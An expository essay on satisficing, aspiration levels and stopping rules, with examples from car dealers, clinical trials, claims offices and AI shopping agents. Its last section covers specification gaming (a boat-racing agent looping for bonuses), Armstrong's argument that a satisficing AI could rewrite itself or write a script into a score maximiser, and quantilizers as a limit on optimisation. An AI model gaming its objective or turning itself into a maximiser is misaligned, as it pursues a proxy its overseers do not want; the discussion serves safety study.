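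A dealer's pricing rule consists of a starting price, how long the dealer holds it, and how much the dealer cuts it if the car has not sold. On average, dealers set the starting price slightly below the midpoint between the prices of the cheapest and most expensive matching cars. Those who changed their prices waited about 33 days and then cut them by about 3.4%. The price of a car advertised at €25,000 would fall to €24,150 after about a month and to about €23,330 after two.

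| Pricing pattern | Dealers |
|---|---|
| Hold each price for the same time, then cut it | 320 |
| Cut the price after shorter and shorter intervals | 171 |
| Never change the price | 117 |
| No clear pattern | 20 |

Artinger and Gigerenzer count the first three groups, 97% of dealers, as users of an aspiration level. But a dealer who names one price and waits has a level without adapting it. Dealers who adapted theirs made up 78% of the total and offered 95% of the cars. However, 70% of dealers said in interviews that they consulted online platforms or market surveys before deciding how much to cut.

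The rule produces "cheap twins", cars priced below a matching car on the same lot because they have been there longer. For 14% of the cars, the dealer advertised a matching car at a different price on the same day.

The study also compared the dealers' rule with an equilibrium model that the economist Hal Varian published in 1980. In an equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing strategy alone. In Varian's model, some buyers look for the lowest price and others do not, so sellers set prices at random within a range. The model correctly predicted that both the average price and the spread of prices would rise with the number of matching cars on offer, but it failed to describe how individual dealers behaved. Sellers who picked prices at random would raise them about as often as they lowered them, but 97% of the dealers' price changes were cuts.

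Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated that the dealers' rules earned an average profit of 18% per car, against 7% for random pricing. The size of the gap is uncertain because they had to treat the last advertised price as the selling price, and they estimated buyers' maximum price from the same advertisements. They did not test the dealers against the more elaborate pricing programs that some firms use. Dealers held prices for about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region, but local conditions and the dealers' own characteristics together explained less than 8% of the variation in how long they held them.

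### A level fixed before the results

A car dealer can learn from a failure to sell and lower the price, but lowering a clinical trial's threshold for success after seeing the results would defeat the threshold's purpose. Researchers testing a treatment that is cheaper or gentler than the standard one often need to show only that it is not worse by more than a certain amount, called the non-inferiority margin. They write this margin into the trial's plan before they see any data.

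Suppose the standard treatment cures 80% of patients and the margin is five percentage points. In a trial, the new treatment cures 79%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from four points worse to two points better. The new treatment passes because even the worse end of the interval is within the margin. A smaller trial might produce the same 79% cure rate but an interval from seven points worse to five points better. The new treatment would then fail because the data would not rule out a loss larger than five points.

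The researchers should base the margin on how much effectiveness patients would give up for the new treatment's other advantages, and it must be smaller than the standard treatment's benefit over a placebo. If a placebo cured 74%, a margin of ten points could allow a treatment no better than the placebo to pass.

The margin is an aspiration level measured from existing practice. The claims office could have set its level the same way, but the software alone makes fewer mistakes than the old office did, so it would have passed with any margin. The manager wanted an improvement, so she or he set an absolute number. The rule about timing applies better to the office. Moving from 30 to 40 was legitimate because the manager was still comparing designs. If the office later averages 43 mistakes a day and the manager raises the limit to 45, the standard no longer tests anything.

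### When several parties hold the standards

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as coalitions whose members never fully settle their conflicting goals. Production managers want steady output, for example, while sales staff want to fill every order quickly. The firm can attend to these goals in turn, smoothing production until customers complain and then serving customers until costs rise. This works because each goal only has to reach an acceptable level, whereas departments that each insisted on a maximum would always be in conflict.

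When people attend to one goal at a time, solving one problem can bring back the last. A claims manager might spend a month reducing mistakes while a backlog grows, then spend the next month clearing the backlog with hurried decisions. Each monthly report would show progress on the current problem, although the office had never met its whole standard on any day. Requiring a design to pass all three parts of the standard at once prevents this.

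According to Artinger and colleagues, the behavioural theory of the firm predicts that an organisation's aspiration level depends on its previous levels, its own recent performance and the performance of similar organisations. As an illustration, give these weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the claims office has a limit of 40 mistakes, makes 34 and sees other offices make 46, its next limit is

0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 34 + 0.2 × 46 = 39.4

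If the other offices made 70 mistakes, the limit would loosen to 44.2, even though the office's own work had not changed. Comparing an office with others can show that a level is too easy, but it can also make poor performance look normal.

Sometimes nobody is in charge of all the parties. Suppose two departments exchange files every week, and each can either complete its files before passing them on or leave gaps for the other to fill. If both complete their files, each scores 3 points, and if neither does, each scores 1. If only one does, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a department always scores more by leaving gaps, whatever the other does, yet both score less when both leave gaps than when both complete their files.

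Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001), in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied satisficing players who meet in this game repeatedly. Each player repeats an action if the last payoff met the aspiration level and otherwise switches. The player then adjusts the level:

new level = λ × old level + (1 − λ) × payoff

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 makes the level change slowly. The player does not need to know the rules of the game or see what the other player did.

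In an example with λ = 0.9, both departments start with an aspiration level of 4 and complete their files. They score 3, which disappoints them, so both switch to leaving gaps, then switch back when they score only 1. Their levels fall a little with each disappointment. By the ninth round, their levels have dropped to 2.83, so when they complete their files again and score 3, both are satisfied and keep completing them. If they had started by leaving gaps, with a level of 0.5, a score of 1 would have satisfied them immediately and they would have kept leaving gaps.

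Cooperation is therefore likely when aspirations start high and fall slowly, as Stimpson and Goodrich (2003) concluded in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*. If aspirations fall quickly, a player who has just scored 0 may soon be content with 1. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) proved a related result for players who are more likely to switch after a larger disappointment and whose aspirations occasionally change at random. Both players eventually cooperate most of the time if their aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random changes are rare enough.

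Players whose levels never change have less room for error. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) shows that only one pairing of fixed levels leads to mutual cooperation. In the example, both levels must be above the 1 point for mutual neglect, because departments with lower levels can settle for neglect. Both must also be no higher than the 3 points for mutual effort, because departments with higher levels will not settle for cooperation.

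Stimpson and Goodrich extended the game to more players and more choices, with each player dividing resources between a private goal and a group goal. Two satisficing players usually ended at or near full cooperation, while programs using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, mostly ended up contributing nothing to the group goal. A satisficing player usually learned to contribute nothing against opponents who were always selfish, which makes it hard to exploit, although a coalition of clever opponents could still manipulate it. Cooperation weakened in larger groups, and with ten players and a moderate number of choices, the average reward fell towards half of what full cooperation would have given. The players were simulated, with fixed payoffs and hundreds of rounds to learn, so the result is more encouraging for two departments that work together every week than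 for ten that seldom do.

### Is the number arbitrary?

A critic can say that the standard of 40 is arbitrary, and that a pass mark ignores by how much a design passes or fails. Suppose one design makes 41 mistakes every day, while another makes 39 on half the days and 200 on the rest. A manager who cares only about the chance of meeting the standard would choose the second design, because it passes half the time and the first never does. Artinger and colleagues describe this coarseness as a problem for models that maximise the probability of reaching a level.

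They cite one remedy, by Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven, which keeps a graded value for every outcome, adds a bonus for the chance of reaching the level and subtracts a penalty for the chance of missing it. This can rule out the design with 200-mistake days, but it needs values and probabilities that the manager lacked. Adding a second level takes less information. Simon allowed for three values as well as two, corresponding to a win, a draw and a loss in chess. The office could call a design satisfactory at up to 40 mistakes and unacceptable if any day might exceed 60. The design with 41 mistakes would then fall between the two levels, and the other would be unacceptable.

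People who satisfice can still compare the options they have already found. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later preferred to summarise the idea as choosing the "best so far", and that people in search experiments generally take the best option they have seen. If the manager has examined two designs that meet the whole standard, one with 34 mistakes and one with 39, the manager can choose the first without searching further.

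Optimisation also needs numbers that somebody picks. The earlier calculation for the office assumed that a wrong decision costs $100, which made a full check of one of the least certain cases worth $5.33. At $200, the check would be worth $10.67. If six minutes of a caseworker's time cost $8, caseworkers should check none of these cases under the $100 assumption and all of them under the $200 assumption. Claimants would find it hard to see how much depended on that choice, but they can understand a limit of 40 wrong decisions a day and argue that it is too high.

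The critic is right about cases where people agree on a price for mistakes and know the odds. A manager can then work out how much to spend on avoiding one more mistake, which can't be worked out from the limit of 40. A single count of mistakes also gives equal weight to refusing someone who is entitled to a benefit and overpaying someone who is not. An office that cannot compare the two on one scale can set a separate limit for each.

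## Choosing a decision rule and a point at which to stop looking

A standard sets the result the office has to reach, but people and programs still need a method for making each decision. When a full calculation isn't feasible, they can use a heuristic, a simple method that uses only part of the available information. In the research tradition that Gigerenzer leads, every heuristic has a search rule for what to look at next, a stopping rule for when to end the search, and a decision rule for choosing based on what was found.

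### Four rules that leave information out

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996, chooses between two options when nobody can yet see which is better. It relies on cues, facts that tend to go with the right answer. A cue's validity is the percentage of correct choices it gives when it is the only cue in use. The rule has four steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue for both options.
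2. If the options differ on that cue, stop and choose the one it favours.
3. If they are the same, go on to the next most valid cue.
4. If no cue separates them, toss a coin.

Tallying gives every cue the same weight. The decision-maker counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the one with the most, or accepts a single option if enough cues favour it.

A fast-and-frugal tree classifies cases through a fixed sequence of questions, any of which can end the process. Artinger and colleagues describe one that David Aikman and others developed for the Bank of England to identify banks at risk of default. The tree classes a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio is below 4.1%, whatever its other strengths. If the bank passes, the next question concerns its market-based capital ratio, and a third question follows if it passes again. The three questions lead to four possible endings, compared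 with eight in a full tree. Because a bad answer to any question leads straight to a warning, this tree misses few weak banks but raises more false alarms. A regulator more worried about false alarms could keep the same questions in the same order but let a good answer end the process instead. The claims office's practice of checking the 300 least certain cases is a tree with one question.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who have no time to compare options, such as fire commanders. In Klein's model of recognition-primed choice, an experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, and a plausible response comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, acts if it seems to work, and otherwise adjusts it or tries the next response that occurs to them. This is satisficing in which experience determines the order in which options are considered. It works only for people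 who have seen many similar cases and learned how they ended, so a caseworker who never hears the results of appeals has little basis for using it.

### Two claims and time for one check

Suppose a caseworker has six minutes left, enough for one full check, and wants to check whichever of claims A and B the software is more likely to have got wrong. Old records supply four warning signs.

| Warning sign | Validity | Claim A | Claim B |
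|---|---|---|---|
| The software's certainty is low | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| The claimant's income changed this year | 75% | Yes | No |
| A document is missing | 70% | No | Yes |
| The claimant has not claimed before | 65% | No | Yes |

Both claims show the first sign, but only claim A shows the second, so a caseworker using take-the-best checks claim A and never looks at the last two signs. A weighted sum uses all four signs. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a version that weights each cue by its validity. Under this version, claim A scores 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 and claim B scores 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.65 = 2.15, so the caseworker checks B. Tallying also favours B, by three signs to two.

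The answer depends on how steeply the weights fall. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, claim A would score 12 and claim B 11, so the weighted sum would agree with take-the-best. The two methods always agree when each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, because the later signs together can't outweigh an earlier one.

Take-the-best requires more work than it appears to, since somebody must first measure each sign's validity and rank the signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this hidden work among the main objections to the rule as an account of how people think. The objection matters less in an office, where a program can rank the signs once from old records and caseworkers can follow the printed order, much as pilots use their speed cards.

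### How simple rules do on new cases

Regression, the standard statistical way to find weights, chooses the ones that best fit past cases. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with take-the-best on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to fit it, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, despite checking fewer than three cues on average.

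Artinger and colleagues report several similar results. Thomas Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli found that a tallying rule classified early-stage business ventures correctly 83% of the time, against 79% for a linear model. The Bank of England's tree predicted vulnerable banks better than logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and did better still when experts chose the questions and the cut-offs were set statistically. The hiatus heuristic predicts that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was recent enough, and ignores everything else. Across 60 data sets, it was the best single method for predicting whether past events would recur, ahead of logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

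Gigerenzer and close colleagues ran many of these tests, so sceptics' results deserve extra weight. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out to show that a sophisticated model of customer purchases outperformed the hiatus heuristic, but found that the heuristic did as well or better in three industries. However, Nick Chater and others found that standard machine-learning methods, which the 1999 comparison had left out, did just as well as take-the-best.

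A run of successes can also mislead when the cases are few. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts American presidential elections by tallying 13 yes-or-no questions, and forecasts a win for the challenger if six or more answers go against the party in power. Artinger and colleagues credit the method with correctly predicting all ten elections from 1984 to 2020, but in 2024 Lichtman predicted a victory for Kamala Harris, who lost.

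### Bias and variance

A method that estimates a quantity from a sample can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the error that remains on average, however many samples one takes, because the method leaves something out. Variance is how much the estimate jumps about from one sample to another. The two add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance

(Predicting single outcomes adds a third term, the noise that no method can remove.)

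Suppose the claims office handles ten types of claim in equal numbers. The software's true error rate is 3% for five types and 7% for the other five, which averages to the office's 5%. The manager does not know the separate rates and wants to estimate them. A simple rule is to assume 5% for every type. This estimate is always off by two percentage points, so its squared error is 4.

The manager could instead take 20 old claims of each type and count the mistakes. This method is unbiased, but 20 claims might easily contain none, one or two mistakes, giving estimates of 0%, 5% or 10%. Its average squared error is about 24, six times that of the simple rule. With 500 old claims of each type, that error would fall below 1, and counting would be much better than the simple rule. The two methods have equal error at about 118 claims per type.

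Using a heuristic adds some bias but reduces variance. Tallying, for example, estimates no weights, so it can't make errors in estimating them. If this explanation is right, regression should catch up as the data grow, and a comparison in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) fits that pattern. A version of take-the-best beat logistic regression on three data sets. On the fourth, which had many more cases, regression did better except when trained on the smallest share of the data.

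An analyst can combine regression with a heuristic instead of choosing between them. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) adds a penalty to regression that pulls the weights towards those the heuristic would use. The result ranges from ordinary regression with no penalty to the heuristic with a very heavy one. An office can test several penalty strengths on old claims not used in the fitting and keep the one that predicts best.

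### What the two schools disagree about

Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics and biases research programme documented errors that simple rules cause. In one experiment, people were told that 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. People most commonly put the probability that the cab was blue at 80%. But in 1,000 such accidents, the witness would correctly call 120 of the 150 blue cabs blue and wrongly call 170 of the 850 green ones blue. Only 120 of the 290 reports of a blue cab, or 41%, would be right.

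A caseworker could easily make the same mistake. The office's 300 least certain cases contain 80% of the software's errors, but the software got only 13.3% of those cases wrong.

In another experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same outcomes as numbers of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

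Critics have shown that some of these errors depend on wording. In the best-known example, people read about a woman called Linda who sounds politically active, and many rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although it cannot be. The share who did so fell from 77% to 27% when Klaus Fiedler asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. In another experiment, people stopped neglecting background rates after drawing the cases blindly from an urn themselves. A manager can apply the finding about frequencies by telling caseworkers that "40 of these 300 cases are wrong" instead of quoting a percentage.

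Kahneman and Tversky and Gigerenzer's school both accept that heuristics are biased. Kahneman and Tversky counted departures from logic and probability theory as errors, while Gigerenzer's school judges a rule by how well it performs in its environment compared with other rules, so a bias can be an advantage. Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was largely about words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a real disagreement about what rationality requires. The two schools also draw much of their evidence from different classes of problem. The cab question is a problem of risk (although some critics dispute the standard answer), while predicting whether a customer will return is a problem of uncertainty.

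The schools also differ over whether heuristics are always quick and unreflective, as Kahneman held. Baseball players catch a high ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, usually without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 used the same rule deliberately to work out that they could not reach a runway. Both schools invented heuristics. In 1972, Tversky proposed one for choosing among many options, which removes every option that fails on the most important attribute, then on the next, until one is left.

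### When to stop looking

These rules mostly compare options that are already available. When options turn up one at a time, the searcher also needs a rule for when to stop. Mathematicians have found the best stopping rule for some well-defined searches.

The 37% rule applies to an employer who interviews applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and cares only about hiring the best one. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but knows nothing about the rest. The best strategy is to reject the first 37% (more exactly, a fraction 1/e) and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of those. This finds the best applicant about 37% of the time. If the best applicant was in the rejected group, the employer ends up with whoever comes last. Few employers have this all-or-nothing goal. Artinger and colleagues cite work by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller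 showing that goals such as a high average result call for a shorter search.

More often, each look costs something and the searcher can go back to an earlier option. Suppose that options have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, that each look costs c, and that the best option so far is worth a. The next option will be better with probability (100 − a)/100. If it is better, the average gain is (100 − a)/2. The expected gain from one more look is the product of the two, and the searcher should stop when it no longer exceeds the cost. The threshold is therefore the value of a at which

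(100 − a)² / 200 = c

If each look deducts 2 points, (100 − a)² is 400 and the threshold a is 80. One option in five is worth at least 80, so the search takes five looks on average. If each look deducts 0.5 points, the threshold is 90 and the search takes ten looks on average.

The threshold depends only on the cost and the spread of values, so it stays the same however many options have failed. *BEACON* (2025), which uses the same theory to decide how many answers to draw from a language model, states this property for any known distribution. The house seller's threshold fell each day because of a deadline, which this searcher does not have.

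When options come from different sources, the economist Martin Weitzman's rule from 1979 gives each source its own threshold. As *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) states the rule, the searcher opens the source with the highest threshold first and stops when the best result so far exceeds the thresholds of all unopened sources. Suppose opening a second source also deducts 2 points, and this source is worth 100 with a probability of one in four and otherwise nothing. Its average value is only 25, against 50 for the first source, but its threshold is 92 because (100 − 92)/4 = 2. The searcher should therefore open the second source first. If it yields nothing, the first source is still available, and if it yields 100, the searcher can stop. With one option from each source, this order yields 59 points on average after deductions, and the reverse order yields 58.6.

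People who don't know the spread of values can use cruder rules. Under the one-bounce rule, a shopper collects at least two price quotes, continues while each is lower than the last, and stops at the first that is higher. Most taxi drivers in a 2020 study by Artinger and colleagues seemed to end their shifts after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income. Their hourly earnings were almost impossible to predict, so they had little information on which to base a more elaborate calculation.

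### Cheap options and costly judgement

Considering another option often takes two kinds of work, producing the option and judging it. Software can remove almost all of the first and leave the second unchanged. Suppose the manager of the claims office wants a clearer letter to explain refusals, and each draft's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The manager used to write each draft, but a language model now writes them with no work from the manager.

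| Cost of writing a draft | Cost of judging it | Threshold | Drafts judged | Average quality | Quality minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| 0 | 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 0 | 2 | 90 (too high) | 10 | 95 | 75 |

In the first two rows, writing made up most of the cost. When drafts are free to write, it is worth holding out for 90, and the result improves by ten points. But the manager now reads ten drafts instead of five, so the judging effort doubles even though the total cost halves.

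In the last two rows, judging alone takes away 2 points per draft. The manager should stop at 80, after about five drafts, however many the model can produce. A manager who holds out for 90 because drafts are plentiful will get a better letter but lose more in reading time than the improvement is worth. To benefit from plentiful drafts, the office would also have to reduce the time spent judging, for instance by having software discard the weakest drafts first, which helps only if the software can identify them.

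### Advice that ends the search too early

Advice from software also affects how much information people gather themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person reasons perfectly and weighs the quality of the decision against the cost of gathering information, but the patients or claimants affected care only about the quality.

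In the paper's main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 point for the 30% of patients with a mild condition and 3 points for the 10% with a severe one, but it does 3 points of harm to the remaining 60%. No treatment scores 0. Without advice, the doctor runs tests that deduct 0.244 points on average and makes decisions worth 0.364, for a net value of 0.120.

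Now a program identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treatment would harm two in three of the others, and further tests are no longer worthwhile for the doctor, who therefore treats none of them. The net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor has stopped testing, but the quality of the decisions falls by 17.6%. Patients with the mild condition are worse off because nobody now tries to find them.

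The program is never wrong and the doctor does not trust it too much, so this is different from over-reliance. Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever harmful advice exists, one can make advice steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions worse before they get better.

They also prove that advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions in the model when only two states are possible, such as a claimant being entitled to a benefit or not. Advice can lower it when an office sorts claims into several categories. In an example with three serious categories and one routine one, advice drew attention towards the routine category and reduced decision quality by about 0.6%. These results assume ideal reasoners, so the size of the effect among real caseworkers has to be measured. A manager can watch for it by recording how many documents and records caseworkers open after they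 see the software's advice, and how many of their decisions are right.

### How many recommendations to show

An assistant that offers several options leaves more of the search to the user. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how many options the assistant should offer. In their model, the user describes what they want, which takes effort, the assistant replies with a list, and the user picks the best item. A fuller description makes the items more relevant, and a longer list covers what the user left out.

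The list of recommendations has to grow quickly with the number of features that matter. If a user leaves two features open and each has three levels, there are nine combinations to cover, and a third open feature makes 27. In the model, the best length grows exponentially, although usually at a low rate. At a rate of 0.15 per feature, the best length would be four or five recommendations for ten features and about 20 for 20 features.

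The best mix of describing and browsing depends on how the assistant picks items. If it draws them at random according to its beliefs about the user's taste, the user often does best with a partial description and a list of several items. If its designers can tune how closely the items follow the description, and there are many features, it is best to rely only on description or only on browsing, whichever takes less effort.

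In the model, the effort of browsing grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from five items to ten adds as much effort as going from 50 to 100. A caseworker who reads each item in full spends roughly the same effort on every one, as in the letter example, and should probably see a shorter list than the model recommends.

A system can also ask the user a question instead of considering a longer list of options. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a household assistant that receives vague requests, such as to put "a fruit" on the table. The assistant scores the possible objects with simple heuristics based on the wording, the recent conversation and the user's habits, and asks for clarification only when necessary. In simulated homes, it outperformed systems that relied on large language models.

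### AI agents that take the first offer

People increasingly leave the whole search to software. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which AI assistants bought meals and building services from AI agents representing businesses. The assistants had instructions to find a business that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. They could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

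The assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

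Bansal and colleagues describe this behaviour as satisficing with the first acceptable offer. If so, the assistants' mistake was setting the acceptable level too low, not satisficing. In the earlier example, where each look deducts 2 points, someone who takes the first option whatever its value scores 48 on average after deductions. A minimum of 50 would raise this average to 71, and the correct minimum of 80 would raise it to 80. The assistants knew the average price of what their customers wanted, so a designer could have given them a price ceiling as well as a list of requirements.

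When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, though they did not test this explanation separately. Stopping early does little damage when every option is good. When the assistants instead received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

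Several later studies test newer models, mainly on how they respond to the order of options on a page. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features but differed in which ones they favored. On the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) examined 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. It found that AI agents searched more extensively than people do, and that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning.

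Other results are less reassuring. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour early options. In over 80,000 experiments with 17 agents, the MIT Media Lab found that order, ratings, prices and nudges largely determined the agents' choices.

In the Magentic experiments, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses at different places in a list, but when offers arrived one after another, all three favoured the first they received. A designer can avoid relying on an agent to wait for later offers by collecting offers until a deadline and then presenting them together in random order. Businesses then gain nothing by answering a second sooner, and the agent makes a comparison that the stronger models handle fairly well.

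## Giving the software a goal it can satisfy

AI shoppers that take the first offer search too little. A program that looks for the highest possible score searches too much, and a process meant to produce only a good enough result may still contain such a program. The score stands in for what people want, and a thorough search tends to find options that score highly but that people don't want.

### Why the highest score is suspect

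Suppose the manager of the claims office has 1,000 drafts of the refusal letter and lets a program choose one. The program scores each draft from 0 to 100, with higher scores for drafts it predicts will lead to fewer appeals, because people who understand a refusal are less likely to contest it. For 999 drafts, a higher score means a clearer letter. The remaining draft leaves out the right to appeal, so hardly anyone would appeal, and it gets the top score. A program that maximises the score will always choose this draft, whereas a manager picking at random would choose it one time in 1,000.

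More searching makes the problem worse. If one draft in 1,000 has this fault, a program choosing from ten drafts will come across it about 1% of the time, and a program choosing from 5,000 will do so 99% of the time.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody uses it as a target. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples from machine learning. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same bonus and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew long legs and fell over. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a milder case. GEPA, a program that automatically tunes AI agents, produced strong gains on the tasks it was tuning for, but its changes helped little on new tasks or made performance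 worse.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can never fully close the gap between what they intend and what the system learns, because training never meets its objective exactly and no formal objective captures everything they intend. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, the paper concludes that optimisation must be limited. The argument has little force in chess, where winning is the whole goal, but much more in the claims office, where the manager cannot list every way a letter could be bad.

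### A program that accepts anything above a threshold

The simplest limit is Simon's, where the program takes the first draft that scores at least 80. If the scores are spread evenly, about 200 drafts pass, and a program that reads them in random order has a 1-in-200 chance of choosing the bad one. With a threshold of 99, about ten drafts pass and the chance rises to 1 in 10. If the threshold is so high that only the bad draft passes, the program is certain to choose it, as a maximiser would.

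Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers a program that is content once its expected result reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten. If U is the quantity that the program cares about and E is the expected value, then in general

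E(U, given a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U)

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A program that can rewrite itself could therefore meet its target by becoming a maximiser, and this may be easier than working out a complicated plan. A program that cannot rewrite itself might build a maximiser instead. For example, an AI agent asked for a letter scoring at least 80 could write a short script that returns the highest-scoring of the 1,000 drafts. The result would pass the threshold, and it would be the bad letter.

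A commenter on the post gave a case where a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximiser. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to a final round, where the host offers nine and, if she refuses, ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which gives (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Other readers pointed out that a contestant who could commit to a whole strategy beforehand would not need to become a maximiser. She would plan to refuse the nine, although in this game that makes her behave like one.

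Readers also objected that a program already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to, since changing and staying the same both meet the threshold. This claim is weaker than the one in the post's title, but it is still concerning because a threshold doesn't determine which of the passing plans the program will choose.

Limiting how many paperclips count, so that any beyond nine add no value, solves part of the problem. A one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is almost worthless under this cap, whereas a program with a target for the average would accept it because the average is ten. But a capped program is still a maximiser, and after making nine paperclips it can keep counting them to become more certain that they are all there.

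### Drawing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that does specify how to choose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work on the quantilizer, which she presented in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. Start from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a competent person would do and how often.
2. Rank the actions by score.
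3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the distribution.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0. The probabilities inside it originally add up to q and now have to add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q. (An action on the boundary may get less.) For every action, then,

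Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted distribution's expected harm. The first is at most 1/q times the second, whatever the harm is and however poorly the score accounts for it. If 1 in 1,000 actions drawn from the trusted distribution leads to disaster and q is 5%, the quantilizer's probability of disaster is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, or 1 in 50.

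In the letter example, the best 5% are 50 drafts, including the bad one, so the chance of picking it is exactly 1 in 50. A smaller q gives a higher average score but weaker protection. The last column of the table assumes that sending the bad letter does as much harm as losing 1,000 points.

| Fraction q | Chance of the bad letter | Average score | Average score minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
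| 100% (any draft) | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 95 | 85 |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 97.5 | 77.5 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1% (top draft only) | Certain | 100 | −900 |

At that price, the best q is about 14%. A manager who cannot put a price on the bad letter can instead set an aspiration level for its probability. If the highest acceptable chance is 1 in 50, q should be at least 5%.

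*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. But a common shortcut has the same bound. If a program draws 20 drafts from the trusted source and picks the best, the chance that it picks a particular draft is at most 20 times that draft's original probability, because the draft must be among the 20. For the bad letter, the chance is again at most 1 in 50.

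*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) argues that a quantilizer is safer than a program that maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions, because the quantilizer spreads its choices. The program with the penalty still settles on a single action, and if that action is harmful, it will take it every time.

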